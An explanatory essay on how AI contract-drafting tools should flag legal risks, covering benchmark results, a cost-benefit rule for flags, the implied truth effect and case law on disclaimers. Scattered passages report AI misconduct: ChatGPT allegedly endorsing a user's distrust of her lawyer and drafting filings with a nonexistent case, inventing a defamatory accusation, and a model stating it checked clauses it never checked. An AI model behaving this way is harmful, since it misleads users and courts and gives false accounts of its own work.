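With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, the average hit rate rose from 68% to 81%. PPV rose on every contract, to between 48% and 84%, and the implied false-alarm rate fell to about 4% to 6%. Results also became more consistent. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly about each rule, it was right 76% of the time in a single run but right in all ten repeated runs only 69% of the time, so a user could see a flag disappear by running the check again. PolicyGuard's figures were 93% and 92%.

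Malik and colleagues work for Fujitsu and tested their own system on one company's guidelines, so other companies may see smaller gains. Newer models may also benefit less from the system. On a smaller set of 40 rules and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85% accuracy from the raw guidelines, close to the 87% PolicyGuard reached with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Flagging risks is harder for a drafting tool meant for the public than for one built for a company. A company can write down that it wants a ten-day deadline, but how the law treats a freelancer's non-compete depends on a statute, conflicting court decisions and facts about the freelancer. Breaking the problem into separate questions would still help, because one of them would be which state's law governs the contract.

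*The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), from the contract-review software company LegalOn, makes a similar case for checking one point at a time. It compares LegalOn's product with general models in 3,282 pairs of reviews. LegalOn claims that general models tend to find the right topic but miss details, such as a numerical limit or the absence of a required statement. Its product checked each requirement separately, while the general models checked them all in a single pass, so any difference could come from the product's legal training, its method or both. An AI judge chose between the two reviews in each pair, and the results include no hit rates or false-alarm rates. The reported errors are still useful for others to test.

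Guha and colleagues show that a vendor's choice of test can matter a great deal. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool gave fabricated or false information for 33% of queries. The company replied that its internal tests had found errors in 10%, but nobody can explain the gap without seeing its test questions. Another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a test that very simple word-counting software could answer almost perfectly. Guha and colleagues conclude that the public has little reliable information about how well commercial legal tools work.

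### Risk warnings in contracts that AI drafts

Most of these tests ask a model to review a contract it did not write. LegalBenchmarks.ai looked at what AI tools add unprompted when they write the draft themselves. Its report covers 13 AI tools and 30 drafting tasks from practising lawyers. In-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience did the same tasks. beSpacific's *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting* describes the report as preliminary findings from September 2025.

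Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* reports that specialist legal tools gave explicit risk warnings in 83% of their outputs on tasks with a high risk that a clause would be unenforceable or break a rule. General tools gave them in 55%, and the lawyers gave none. In one task, AI tools raised the issue that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law, and the lawyers did not. The problem with the studio's clause 9 is similar.

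The result shows that AI tools often mention legal risks even without a separate review step. It does not show that the warnings were correct, or that readers would have changed the contract because of them. The high-risk tasks also don't measure how often the same tools warn about harmless clauses, so the tools' false-alarm rates are unknown.

The comparison with lawyers is weaker still, and it doesn't show that experienced lawyers overlook every serious risk. If the instructions asked only for a draft, a lawyer might well have delivered one without comments and saved any concerns for a call with the client. There were also few lawyers' drafts to compare. The study assessed 450 outputs, so if each tool produced one draft per task, there could have been only one or two human drafts per task.

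Greater overall reliability does not explain the specialist tools' extra warnings. Their drafts were reliable 57.6% of the time, compared with 58.3% for general tools. Specialist tools may give more warnings because companies selling to lawyers set them up to comment on risk, which providers of general chatbots could also do. The general tools in the study included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models may already behave differently.

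### Deciding whether to raise a flag

A flag is worth raising if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the trouble it causes. That depends on four things: the probability that the clause is defective (*p*), the loss the user would avoid by acting on a correct flag (*L*), the chance that she acts on it (*a*) and the cost in attention (*c*). In the simplest case, a tool should raise the flag if:

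p × a × L > c

This version suits a lawyer who can recognise and dismiss false alarms. The studio owner may not be able to, so the rule also needs the value she loses if she gives up a sound clause (*K*). If she is equally likely to act on a right or a wrong flag, the rule becomes:

a × [p × L − (1 − p) × K] > c

These numbers are invented. Suppose there is an 80% chance that California law governs the studio's contract, and a 90% chance that the ban in clause 7 is void if it does. *p* is then 72%, ignoring any chance that the ban is void under another state's law. Suppose relying on a void ban would cost the owner $1,000 on average, a valid ban would be worth $500 to her, and she has a 30% chance of acting on the flag. If reading the flag takes five minutes and her time is worth $60 an hour, the cost in attention is $5.

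The expected benefit is 0.3 × (0.72 × $1,000 − 0.28 × $500), or $174, so the tool should raise the flag. The flag would still be worth raising at any *p* above about 34%. For a lawyer who would lose only the time it takes to read a false alarm, the simpler rule gives a cut-off of 1.7%. The case in *Thomson* for flagging freely and the case for restraint can therefore both be right, for different users.

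Now suppose the studio is in a state that usually enforces reasonable non-competes, and *p* is only 10%. Flagging the clause as probably void would do the owner more harm than good on average, because she would be more likely to give up a valid ban than an invalid one. If the tool doesn't know where the studio is, it should ask which state's law will govern the contract before commenting on the clause.

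Suppose the contract also has a trivial wording inconsistency, calling the freelancer "the Designer" everywhere except in clause 12, which says "the Contractor". The inconsistency is certain, so *p* is 100%, and the owner would probably agree to fix it, so *a* might be 90%. But anyone is very unlikely to think clause 12 meant a different person. If the average loss is $2, the flag is worth $1.80, which is less than the $5 it costs to read. Clause 7 is therefore the only one of the two worth flagging, even though the problem in clause 12 is more certain.

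A provider could estimate some of these figures from its own records. Lawyers could test how often flags on each type of clause are right, and users' edits would show how often they act on them. The size of the loss is harder to measure, but even rough categories would stop a tool from rating a possible lawsuit and a missing comma as equally serious. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole clauses. Its "Max Severity Principle" is designed to stop high marks on other points from hiding a critical legal defect.

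Flags also take up more of the reader's attention as they accumulate, so a tool should assess them together. It could rank possible flags by expected benefit, show the most beneficial first and stop when the next one is not worth the interruption. In the studio's contract, the non-compete would come near the top. The tool could change "Contractor" to "Designer" itself and mention it in a single line with any other tidying, where the owner can check it.

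## Whether flagging some clauses makes the rest look safe

A tool that shows only its most useful flags leaves most of the contract unmarked. If the studio's contract has 15 clauses and the assistant flags clauses 7 and 9, the owner may assume the other 13 are sound because they have no flags.

That possibility is the best argument for keeping a general statement, such as "this is not legal advice", on a draft that already has specific flags. The argument has four steps:

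1. The owner takes a flag on one clause as evidence that the tool checked the whole contract.
2. She infers that the clauses without a flag passed the check.
3. The tool misses some defects.
4. She therefore trusts some defective clauses more than she would have without any flags.

A general statement might interrupt this reasoning at the second step, by reminding her that an unflagged clause can still be bad.

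### The implied truth effect

The best evidence for the argument comes from research on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines that had no warnings. They had predicted this with a Bayesian model of a reader who doesn't know whether fact-checkers have checked a particular headline. If they might have, the lack of a warning is a reason to believe the headline a little more.

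In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon's online work platform rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the 12 false headlines had a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The researchers converted the four-point ratings to a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). False headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the group with tags, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones averaged 0.229.

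An increase of 0.009 is tiny, but the tags themselves lowered the average rating by only 0.033. Across all untagged headlines, true and false, the gain in belief was about a third as large as the tags' effect.

The second experiment used a much more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, who had all said they would share political content online, saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

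| Stamps shown | Would share false headlines stamped "FALSE" | Would share false headlines with no stamp | Would share true headlines with no stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

When the researchers used only "FALSE" stamps, people were 6.4 points more willing than the control group to share false headlines that had no stamp. When the researchers also marked true headlines, people were slightly less willing than the control group to share the unstamped ones.

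Participants' explanations fit this pattern. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones. That share fell to 16.0% when true headlines had stamps too.

### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

Other evidence is mixed. Clayton and colleagues found no measurable effect on untagged false headlines, but their estimates (increases of 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale) were close to the first experiment's result of about 0.03 on the same scale. Their study was too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect that small. In another experiment, short corrections from other social media users had no detectable effect on uncorrected posts. Those corrections also had little effect on the posts they were attached to, so there may have been little effect to spread to other posts.

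A more recent study found a similar effect with labels on AI-generated pictures. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claims in illustrated news posts were true. Some pictures were human-made and others AI-generated. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on the AI pictures, and a third saw the same label applied with some mistakes.

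People in the two groups that saw labels were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI pictures. But they were more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with AI ones. Overall, they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false. The labels did not make people more likely to believe true claims with human-made pictures, so the results only partly match the implied truth effect.

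The label described only how the picture was made, but people used it to judge the claim. The studio owner could make a similar mistake by assuming that a clause with no flag is safe. If the assistant checks only whether a court would enforce each clause, an unflagged clause may be valid but still a bad deal for her.

### Whether the argument holds for contracts

The owner has more reason than a Facebook user to believe that somebody checked everything. Fact-checkers obviously cannot read every post, and Pennycook and colleagues suggest the effect may be smaller when people think most headlines go unchecked. But the assistant wrote all 15 clauses, so the owner may reasonably assume it has also checked them. A flag that cites section 16600 also makes the check look expert.

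Flags could also have the opposite effect. If the flag on clause 7 shows the owner that the assistant will write a ban courts are unlikely to enforce, she may read the other clauses more carefully. None of these experiments used a contract, so they cannot show which reaction is more common.

Flags can still do more good than harm even though the tool will miss some defects, as it did in the earlier 40-clause example. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase the average belief in false headlines, and their spread, only if fact-checkers tagged fewer than about a third of them.

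If flags on defective clauses worked like the "FALSE" stamps on false headlines, they would reduce trust by 13.7 points in the defective clauses they marked and raise it by 6.4 points in the ones they missed. A tool that caught 80% of defects would then lose only about 12% of its benefit to this implied truth effect. At a hit rate of 57%, the lowest in the earlier test of GPT-4.1 on five non-disclosure agreements, it would lose about 35%. These estimates treat all defects as equally harmful, so they understate the loss if the tool tends to miss the most harmful ones.

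### How much trust an unflagged clause deserves

Some of the extra trust is justified. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true, compared with 50% of headlines overall. In the group that saw both kinds of stamp, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so the lack of a stamp was no longer a reason for extra trust.

The same reasoning applies to a contract, provided the tool really checked the clause. As in the formula for PPV, *b* is the share of defective clauses, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If *q* is the probability that the tool checked this clause for the relevant kind of problem, then:

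P(defective | no flag) = b(1 − qh) / [b(1 − qh) + (1 − b)(1 − qf)]

In the first Bayes example, 10% of clauses are defective, and the tool flags 80% of defective clauses and 10% of sound ones.

| Probability that the tool checked the clause (*q*) | Chance that an unflagged clause is defective |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 0% | 10% |

If the tool checked the clause, the owner is right to worry about it much less. But if she wrongly assumed it had been checked, she would put the chance of a defect at 2.4% when it is still 10%.

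A tool can also check for something it almost never detects, as GPT-4.1 mini did with unlimited liability in the ContractEval test. The absence of a flag is then about as uninformative as having no check at all.

### A disclaimer or a mark on every clause

A blanket disclaimer could offset some of the unearned trust in a bad clause, but it would also lower trust in sound clauses. The offset may also be small. Clayton and colleagues estimated that adding a general warning to the tags lowered belief in untagged false headlines by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on the four-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

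The results with "TRUE" stamps suggest that a drafting tool could instead put a green tick on each clause that passes, provided it has a third mark for "not checked". The stamps worked because a quarter of the headlines had none, so participants could tell checked headlines from unchecked ones. If the tool ticks every clause it doesn't flag, a tick means the same as no flag did before.

A tick on a defective clause could also mislead the owner. The "TRUE" stamps raised willingness to share true headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%, but they were always correct, and a drafting tool's ticks would sometimes be wrong. A wrong tick might not be much worse than leaving the clause blank, since Pennycook and colleagues found no significant difference between the boost from a "TRUE" stamp and that from having no stamp when only false headlines were marked. Still, 13 ticks would clutter a 15-clause contract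 and make the two flags harder to notice.

### A scope statement for the studio's contract

A scope statement can separate checked clauses from unchecked ones with far fewer marks. For the studio, it might read:

> This check assumes that California law governs the contract. If another state's law applies, you would need to run the check again before relying on it. The assistant checked clauses 1 to 10 and 12 to 15 for terms that a California court might refuse to enforce, and flagged clauses 7 and 9. It did not check clause 11, on tax, so the lack of a flag there is not evidence that the clause is sound.

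From this statement, the owner knows that *q* is 0 for clause 11 and 1 for the rest, at least for problems of enforceability. Unlike "This is not legal advice", the statement also gives her a reason to ask an accountant about clause 11, if she can afford half an hour of professional advice.

The sentence about California matters for the unflagged clauses as well as the flagged ones. If the assistant had assumed the law of a state that enforces reasonable non-competes, clause 7 might have passed without a flag. The owner would then have a void non-compete, the same disclaimer and no warning about the clause.

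Early chatbots often made this kind of mistake. Ryan and Hardie, in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, describe a 2024 study at the Open University in Britain that put six questions from the university's free law clinic to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. The first answers often relied on American law, and this was often not obvious. For most questions, the researchers had to ask whether any English law covered the problem to get an answer based on English law.

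All the chatbots said they were not meant to give legal advice and recommended professional help. An English tenant could have read and believed that disclaimer and still not known that the answer described another country's law. A line naming the country would have shown this. Some answers also relied on old law, such as the fault-based divorce rules that England and Wales replaced in April 2022. That is a reason to include the date of the law in a scope statement. These chatbots are obsolete, so the study does not show how often current tools choose the wrong law.

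The second headline experiment suggests that a scope statement needs to be specific. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, and that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or found to be true. Even so, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought the unstamped headlines had all passed a check. If a drafting tool warned only that "unflagged clauses may not have been checked", many users would probably still think those clauses had all passed. Naming clause 11 should work better, although the experiment tested marks on individual headlines, not a written list.

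### How a scope statement turns into boilerplate

A provider could easily reduce a scope statement to a blanket disclaimer, such as "This check assumes the law of your state and may not cover every issue," which would fit any contract. A useful test is whether the provider could have written the statement before seeing the user's request.

Long lists of unchecked subjects have a similar problem. A cautious provider might attach the same list to every draft, covering tax, insurance, immigration, data protection and a dozen other subjects. Each item would be accurate, but the owner would have to find the one that mattered to her contract, and after a few drafts she would probably stop looking. It would be better to name only the gaps that affect her contract and to repeat "not checked" beside clause 11, where she will see it as she reads.

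Even a specific scope statement could be false. A language model can write "the assistant checked clauses 1 to 10" without having checked them, because such statements are usually worded that way. A false statement would add to the unearned trust it was supposed to prevent. Providers can avoid this by having ordinary software build the list of checked clauses from a record of the checks. That is easiest for a system like PolicyGuard, which asks the model separate questions about each contract, because the software can list each question and the clauses it covered.

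## When the law accepts a disclaimer and when it demands a specific warning

The disclaimer "This is not legal advice" can protect a provider against one kind of legal claim and be almost irrelevant to another. If a regulator accuses a company of practising law without a licence, courts look at the service the company offered. A defamation claim depends partly on how a reader would have understood the words, and a product liability claim may depend on whether users learned enough about a danger to avoid it.

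### The Texas exemption for software

In the late 1990s, Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions, chose a legal form to suit their answers and filled it in. The committee that enforces Texas's ban on the unauthorized practice of law sued to stop the sales. According to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, a summary on a study site, the program had a disclaimer advising users to consult an attorney, but it appeared only the first time they opened the program and not on the packaging.

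In January 1999, a federal judge ruled that selling the program was the practice of law and banned its sale in Texas. The judge rejected Parsons's argument that nobody can practise law without personal contact with a client, because the Texas definition covered any service that requires legal skill, such as preparing a will or a contract.

The Texas legislature changed its definition of the practice of law within months. Under section 81.101 of the Texas Government Code, selling legal software is not the practice of law if the product "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. In *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* (1999), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban because of the new law and did not decide whether the judge had read the old one correctly.

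The House Research Organization's *HB 1507* (1999), an analysis for Texas legislators, records the arguments over an earlier version of the bill. Supporters said that self-help products were cheap, that there were no documented complaints about them, and that a warning would stop consumers from thinking they never needed a lawyer. Opponents objected to "cyber lawyers", programs that gave an opinion on the user's own facts, and pointed out that people harmed by a bad program could not complain to the State Bar. Others feared that a product could carry the warning while its packaging advertised it as a replacement for a lawyer. The final wording made the warning more prominent, but the exemption still does not prohibit advertising that contradicts the warning.

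Texas therefore gives the provider of a drafting tool a strong reason to use a blanket disclaimer. The same disclaimer satisfies the exemption whether the contract is sound or full of void clauses, and flagging a specific clause gives the provider no further protection.

The exemption changes only what counts as practising law, so it does not stop a customer from suing over a bad contract on other grounds. It also does not override a separate chapter of Texas law that restricts who may charge for preparing documents that affect title to land. A chatbot is probably "computer software" under the statute, but legislators wrote those words in 1999, and the same section lets courts decide whether services it does not list are the practice of law.

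### Tailored output in California

A program's statement about legal advice did not help Frankfort Digital Services in *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (2007), Judge Fletcher's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2002, Jayson Reynoso paid the company $219 for 60 days' access to its bankruptcy software, which the website called "an expert system" that "knows the law". He typed in his debts, income and property, and the program produced a complete set of court forms. It also chose which property to claim as exempt from creditors and cited a section of California law that he had not entered.

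The forms included an automatically generated statement, in Reynoso's name, that he had prepared the bankruptcy himself and that "no one gave me legal advice". The trustee in his case noticed mistakes, asked him about them and learned about the software.

The court concluded that Frankfort had practised law without a licence. The company had claimed legal expertise, and its software did much more than copy a customer's answers into a form. Choosing an exemption for a particular person required legal judgment, even though a computer made the choice. The court upheld fines and an order barring Frankfort from preparing bankruptcy petitions in Northern California. It also left in place an order to refund a year's worth of customers there, because Frankfort had not challenged that order in time.

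The case is an imperfect test of a disclaimer because Frankfort attributed the statement to its customer, and the lower court found that the company had deliberately hidden its role. An honest, prominent notice to users might have counted for more. But the court relied mainly on what the company promised and what the software did, which a notice would not change.

On this reasoning, the sample note on clause 7 carries some risk because it applies California law to the owner's contract. A general guide to non-competes would be safer, because the court noted that impersonal instructions, such as those in a detailed manual, may be permissible. Leaving out the note would not remove the risk, because California's general definition of practising law includes preparing "legal instruments and contracts", so the draft itself could be a problem. The court also limited its decision to Frankfort's system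 and left open whether other software could practise law.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A case in Illinois may show how these rules apply to a general chatbot. In its complaint of 4 March 2026, the US insurer Nippon Life (2026) describes a dispute with Graciela Dela Torre over disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, gave up any further claims, and agreed that the court should dismiss her case "with prejudice", which normally prevents a person from bringing it again. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening it. He told her she had signed a release and the case was over.

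Dela Torre gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. *Emerging Perils Of Ai Providing Legal Advice* (Ware, 2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that ChatGPT said he was. Dela Torre then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion, and she used ChatGPT to write dozens of other filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist.

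Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, not Dela Torre, claiming that OpenAI practised law without a licence, induced her to break the settlement and helped her misuse the courts. According to the National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its losses, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The complaint relies on the Illinois Supreme Court's broad definition of practising law, which covers preparing legal documents "of all kinds" and all legal advice to clients.

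In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

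That agreement may be of little use against Nippon Life, which is not suing as a ChatGPT user and had no part in the conversation. The agreement might help OpenAI argue that it never intended Dela Torre to rely on the advice, but it cannot undo Nippon Life's legal costs.

Nippon Life also uses OpenAI's terms as evidence against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company knew people were using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice but did not ban this until 29 October 2025, after Dela Torre had begun filing. A plaintiff can therefore use a new disclaimer to argue that the company should have added it sooner. This argument may fail, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a party from using later precautions to prove fault.

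Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, finds a tension in OpenAI's position. The company describes ChatGPT both as a tool that widens access to justice and as a system that only predicts words and cannot knowingly induce anyone to do anything. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the system and is responsible for it. The court took a similar approach in the Reynoso case when it held a company liable for automated advice.

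Kalish also notes that Nippon Life, oddly, based its claim on an older law about unlicensed individuals. Illinois has a 1917 law that prohibits corporations from providing legal services, which seems to suit a claim against OpenAI. Because Nippon Life relied on the older law, the court could reject the claim without deciding whether a company can practise law through a chatbot. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

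A specific warning might have mattered more than the terms of use. If ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that her signed release probably barred the motion, Nippon Life would have found it harder to argue that OpenAI encouraged her to file it. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the dispute is about product design and that disclaimers are beside the point. But a warning about the release depends partly on design, because the system would have to detect the problem before it could mention it.

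### New York's proposal on professional advice

When Nippon Life sued, New York's legislature was considering Senate Bill S7263, which would give disclaimers much less weight than Texas does. The bill would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. As introduced, it applies to any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The company operating the chatbot would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but that notice alone would not protect it from liability.

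That clause covers a notice that the chatbot is not human. It does not mention "this is not legal advice", so a provider could argue that this disclaimer still has some legal effect. The argument looks weak because the test is whether the answer itself would be unlawful if an unlicensed person gave it.

In that form, the bill could discourage the most useful warnings, which apply the law to the user's own contract. A cautious provider might keep a general statement about California non-competes and drop the advice to delete clause 7. It might also stop drafting contracts for people in New York, since drafting a contract raises the same legal question as flagging a clause.

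### A disclaimer that counted against a user

Disclaimers can affect a user's rights as well as a provider's. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could see reports a fraud defendant had made with Anthropic's chatbot Claude while working on his defence. His lawyer had not told him to use it. The defendant had argued that the reports were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential.

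Ware explains that the claim failed partly because Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The court took this as evidence that he had not used Claude to get such advice. The disclaimer was probably not decisive, because the court also noted that Claude is not an attorney and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' data. Still, the studio owner should not assume that her conversation about clause 7 would stay private in a lawsuit.

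### Defamation and the reader who knew better

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, warnings did help the provider. Journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

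A statement is usually defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as a fact about someone. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the judge relied on ChatGPT's disclaimers about errors and on Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output.

Riehl received both general and specific warnings. OpenAI's terms stated that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information, which applied to every answer. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the complaint he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was filed after its training data ended. These two warnings were specific to his request and gave him a reason to distrust that particular summary. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* cites both among the circumstances the judge emphasised.

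Riehl was also unusually well placed to doubt what ChatGPT told him. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that Riehl knew chatbots make things up, sat on the gun-rights group's board and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The result might have been different if the reader had known nothing about Walters and ChatGPT had summarised the case without warnings about the link or the date.

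The judge gave other reasons for ruling against Walters. Commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, separates the ruling on warnings from the ruling on fault, which was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was careless enough to be liable. In the passages quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge also counted OpenAI's "robust and recurrent warnings" in its favour when considering negligence. Walters had no actual losses to claim either. Because the judge had several reasons, the case does not show that a disclaimer alone would have been enough, and a ruling by one Georgia trial court does not bind courts elsewhere.

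Before the ruling, another AEI article pointed out that OpenAI's argument implied users should treat ChatGPT's output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law. That position is awkward for a company that also sells the output as useful, and it would be even harder to defend for the maker of a specialist drafting tool, whose customers pay for documents they can send.

Drafting tools raise another problem because the reader may not be the user. Suppose the studio owner asks for a letter to a client who has not paid, and the assistant adds a false statement that the client has a fraud conviction. If she sends the letter to the client's business partner, he sees the accusation without the chat's disclaimer. The Walters ruling does not suggest that he should doubt the letter because she had seen a warning. A flag beside the sentence ("This conviction is not in the information you provided;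 check it or delete it") could stop her from sending the letter.

### What makes a product warning adequate

Product liability law is stricter about what a warning must contain. A seller's *duty to warn* is its obligation to tell users about a product's foreseeable risks. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, a product that works exactly as its maker intended can still be defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence made the product unsafe.

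*Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962) shows how a general caution can fail. A 14-month-old child died after drinking furniture polish. The label warned prominently that the polish could catch fire, and in smaller print that it "may be harmful if swallowed, especially by children". The federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the makers, holding that a warning must be likely to catch a user's attention and give a fair idea of the nature and extent of the danger. The jury could reasonably find that a parent would not learn from "may be harmful" that a small amount could kill.

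The court's two requirements match the attention and comprehension stages of Wogalter's model. If product liability law applies to AI drafting tools at all, the requirements also suggest why "AI can make mistakes" would be a poor warning about a known fault. If a provider's own tests showed that its tool regularly wrote void non-competes for Californian users, those users could not learn from such a general statement what the fault was or how serious it might be.

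A court may find a warning adequate even when it could have been more detailed. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker suffered burns when propane escaped from cylinders he had left near heaters. The cylinders carried a warning that the gas was flammable. He argued that the label should also have told users to close the valves on used cylinders and explained that the gas could explode. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against him. It was concerned that the main burden of an extra warning is the time it takes to read, and that each new item draws attention away from the others.

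An injured person can nearly always think of a warning that would have prevented the accident, but a maker has to write the label before knowing which accident will happen. The court considered the burden of all the warnings the same reasoning would require. This is close to the earlier rule for deciding whether a flag is worth the reader's attention.

A propane label has to serve every buyer, so a line added for one of them takes some of everyone else's attention, but a drafting tool can show a note on non-competes only to people whose contracts contain one. If a court did apply product liability law to such a tool, its maker would find it harder to argue that a specific warning would have crowded out other warnings. The maker could still argue that it had no way of knowing which clauses were defective, or that flagging them would have raised too many false alarms.

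### Whether AI output is a product

American courts have not settled whether these rules apply to what a chatbot writes. They have traditionally applied strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, to physical goods, not ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be one.

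The readers also argued that the publisher should at least have printed a warning. The court considered a specific warning that the book's information was incomplete and a general warning that the publisher had not checked the text. It rejected the specific warning because the publisher had no duty to investigate the book and, without doing so, could not know which warnings were needed. It thought the general warning unnecessary because publishers do not guarantee their authors' accuracy.

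The first reason applies less well to an AI provider. Putnam published someone else's text, while an AI company builds the system that writes the contract and can have a second model check it. But checking every possible contract is a much larger task than checking one book, and a court could decide that providers of general-purpose chatbots have no duty to do it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The decision came at an early stage, before any trial.

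A missing warning system could count as a defect in the app, while a void non-compete looks more like expression. The studio owner would therefore have a better chance arguing that the tool had no step for checking the governing law than objecting to the wording of clause 7. A court might not accept the distinction, because the tool produces the wording and the wording caused her loss.

In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also argued that ChatGPT is not a product. The families and survivors amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the new versions,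 according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Even a clear ruling that ChatGPT is a product might not help the studio owner. Most states do not allow people to recover purely financial losses under product liability law, and leave those losses to contract law and other claims. If she loses clients because her non-compete is void, her loss is financial, with no physical injury or property damage. Product liability law has the strongest requirement for specific warnings, but it will rarely cover a bad contract.

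### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, a company also cannot use a contract to exclude or reduce its liability to an injured person. Courts consider warnings when deciding whether a product is defective, but according to the directive's introductory text, a maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. So neither a drafting tool's terms of use nor a long list of everything AI might get wrong could cancel a valid claim.

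However, it covers only some kinds of loss. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for the loss of data they do not use professionally and for damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. They cannot claim for financial loss alone, and companies cannot claim for their own losses.

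A void clause in a European studio's contract would almost certainly fall outside these rules. The studio's owner would have a better case if a fault in the software erased her family photographs. It is also unclear whether the text a chatbot produces counts as a product, because the directive's definition excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a badly drafted clause is information or a failure of the software that wrote it. A user who has lost only money would have to rely on other law, under which a contractual limit on liability may still be valid.

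### Cautionary statements in securities law

American securities law comes closest to rewarding companies for specific warnings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a *safe harbour*, or protection from certain private lawsuits, for forecasts that turn out to be wrong. One way to qualify is to label the forecast as such and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements". These must identify important factors that could make the actual results differ from the forecast, so a general warning such as "All investments carry risk" is not enough.

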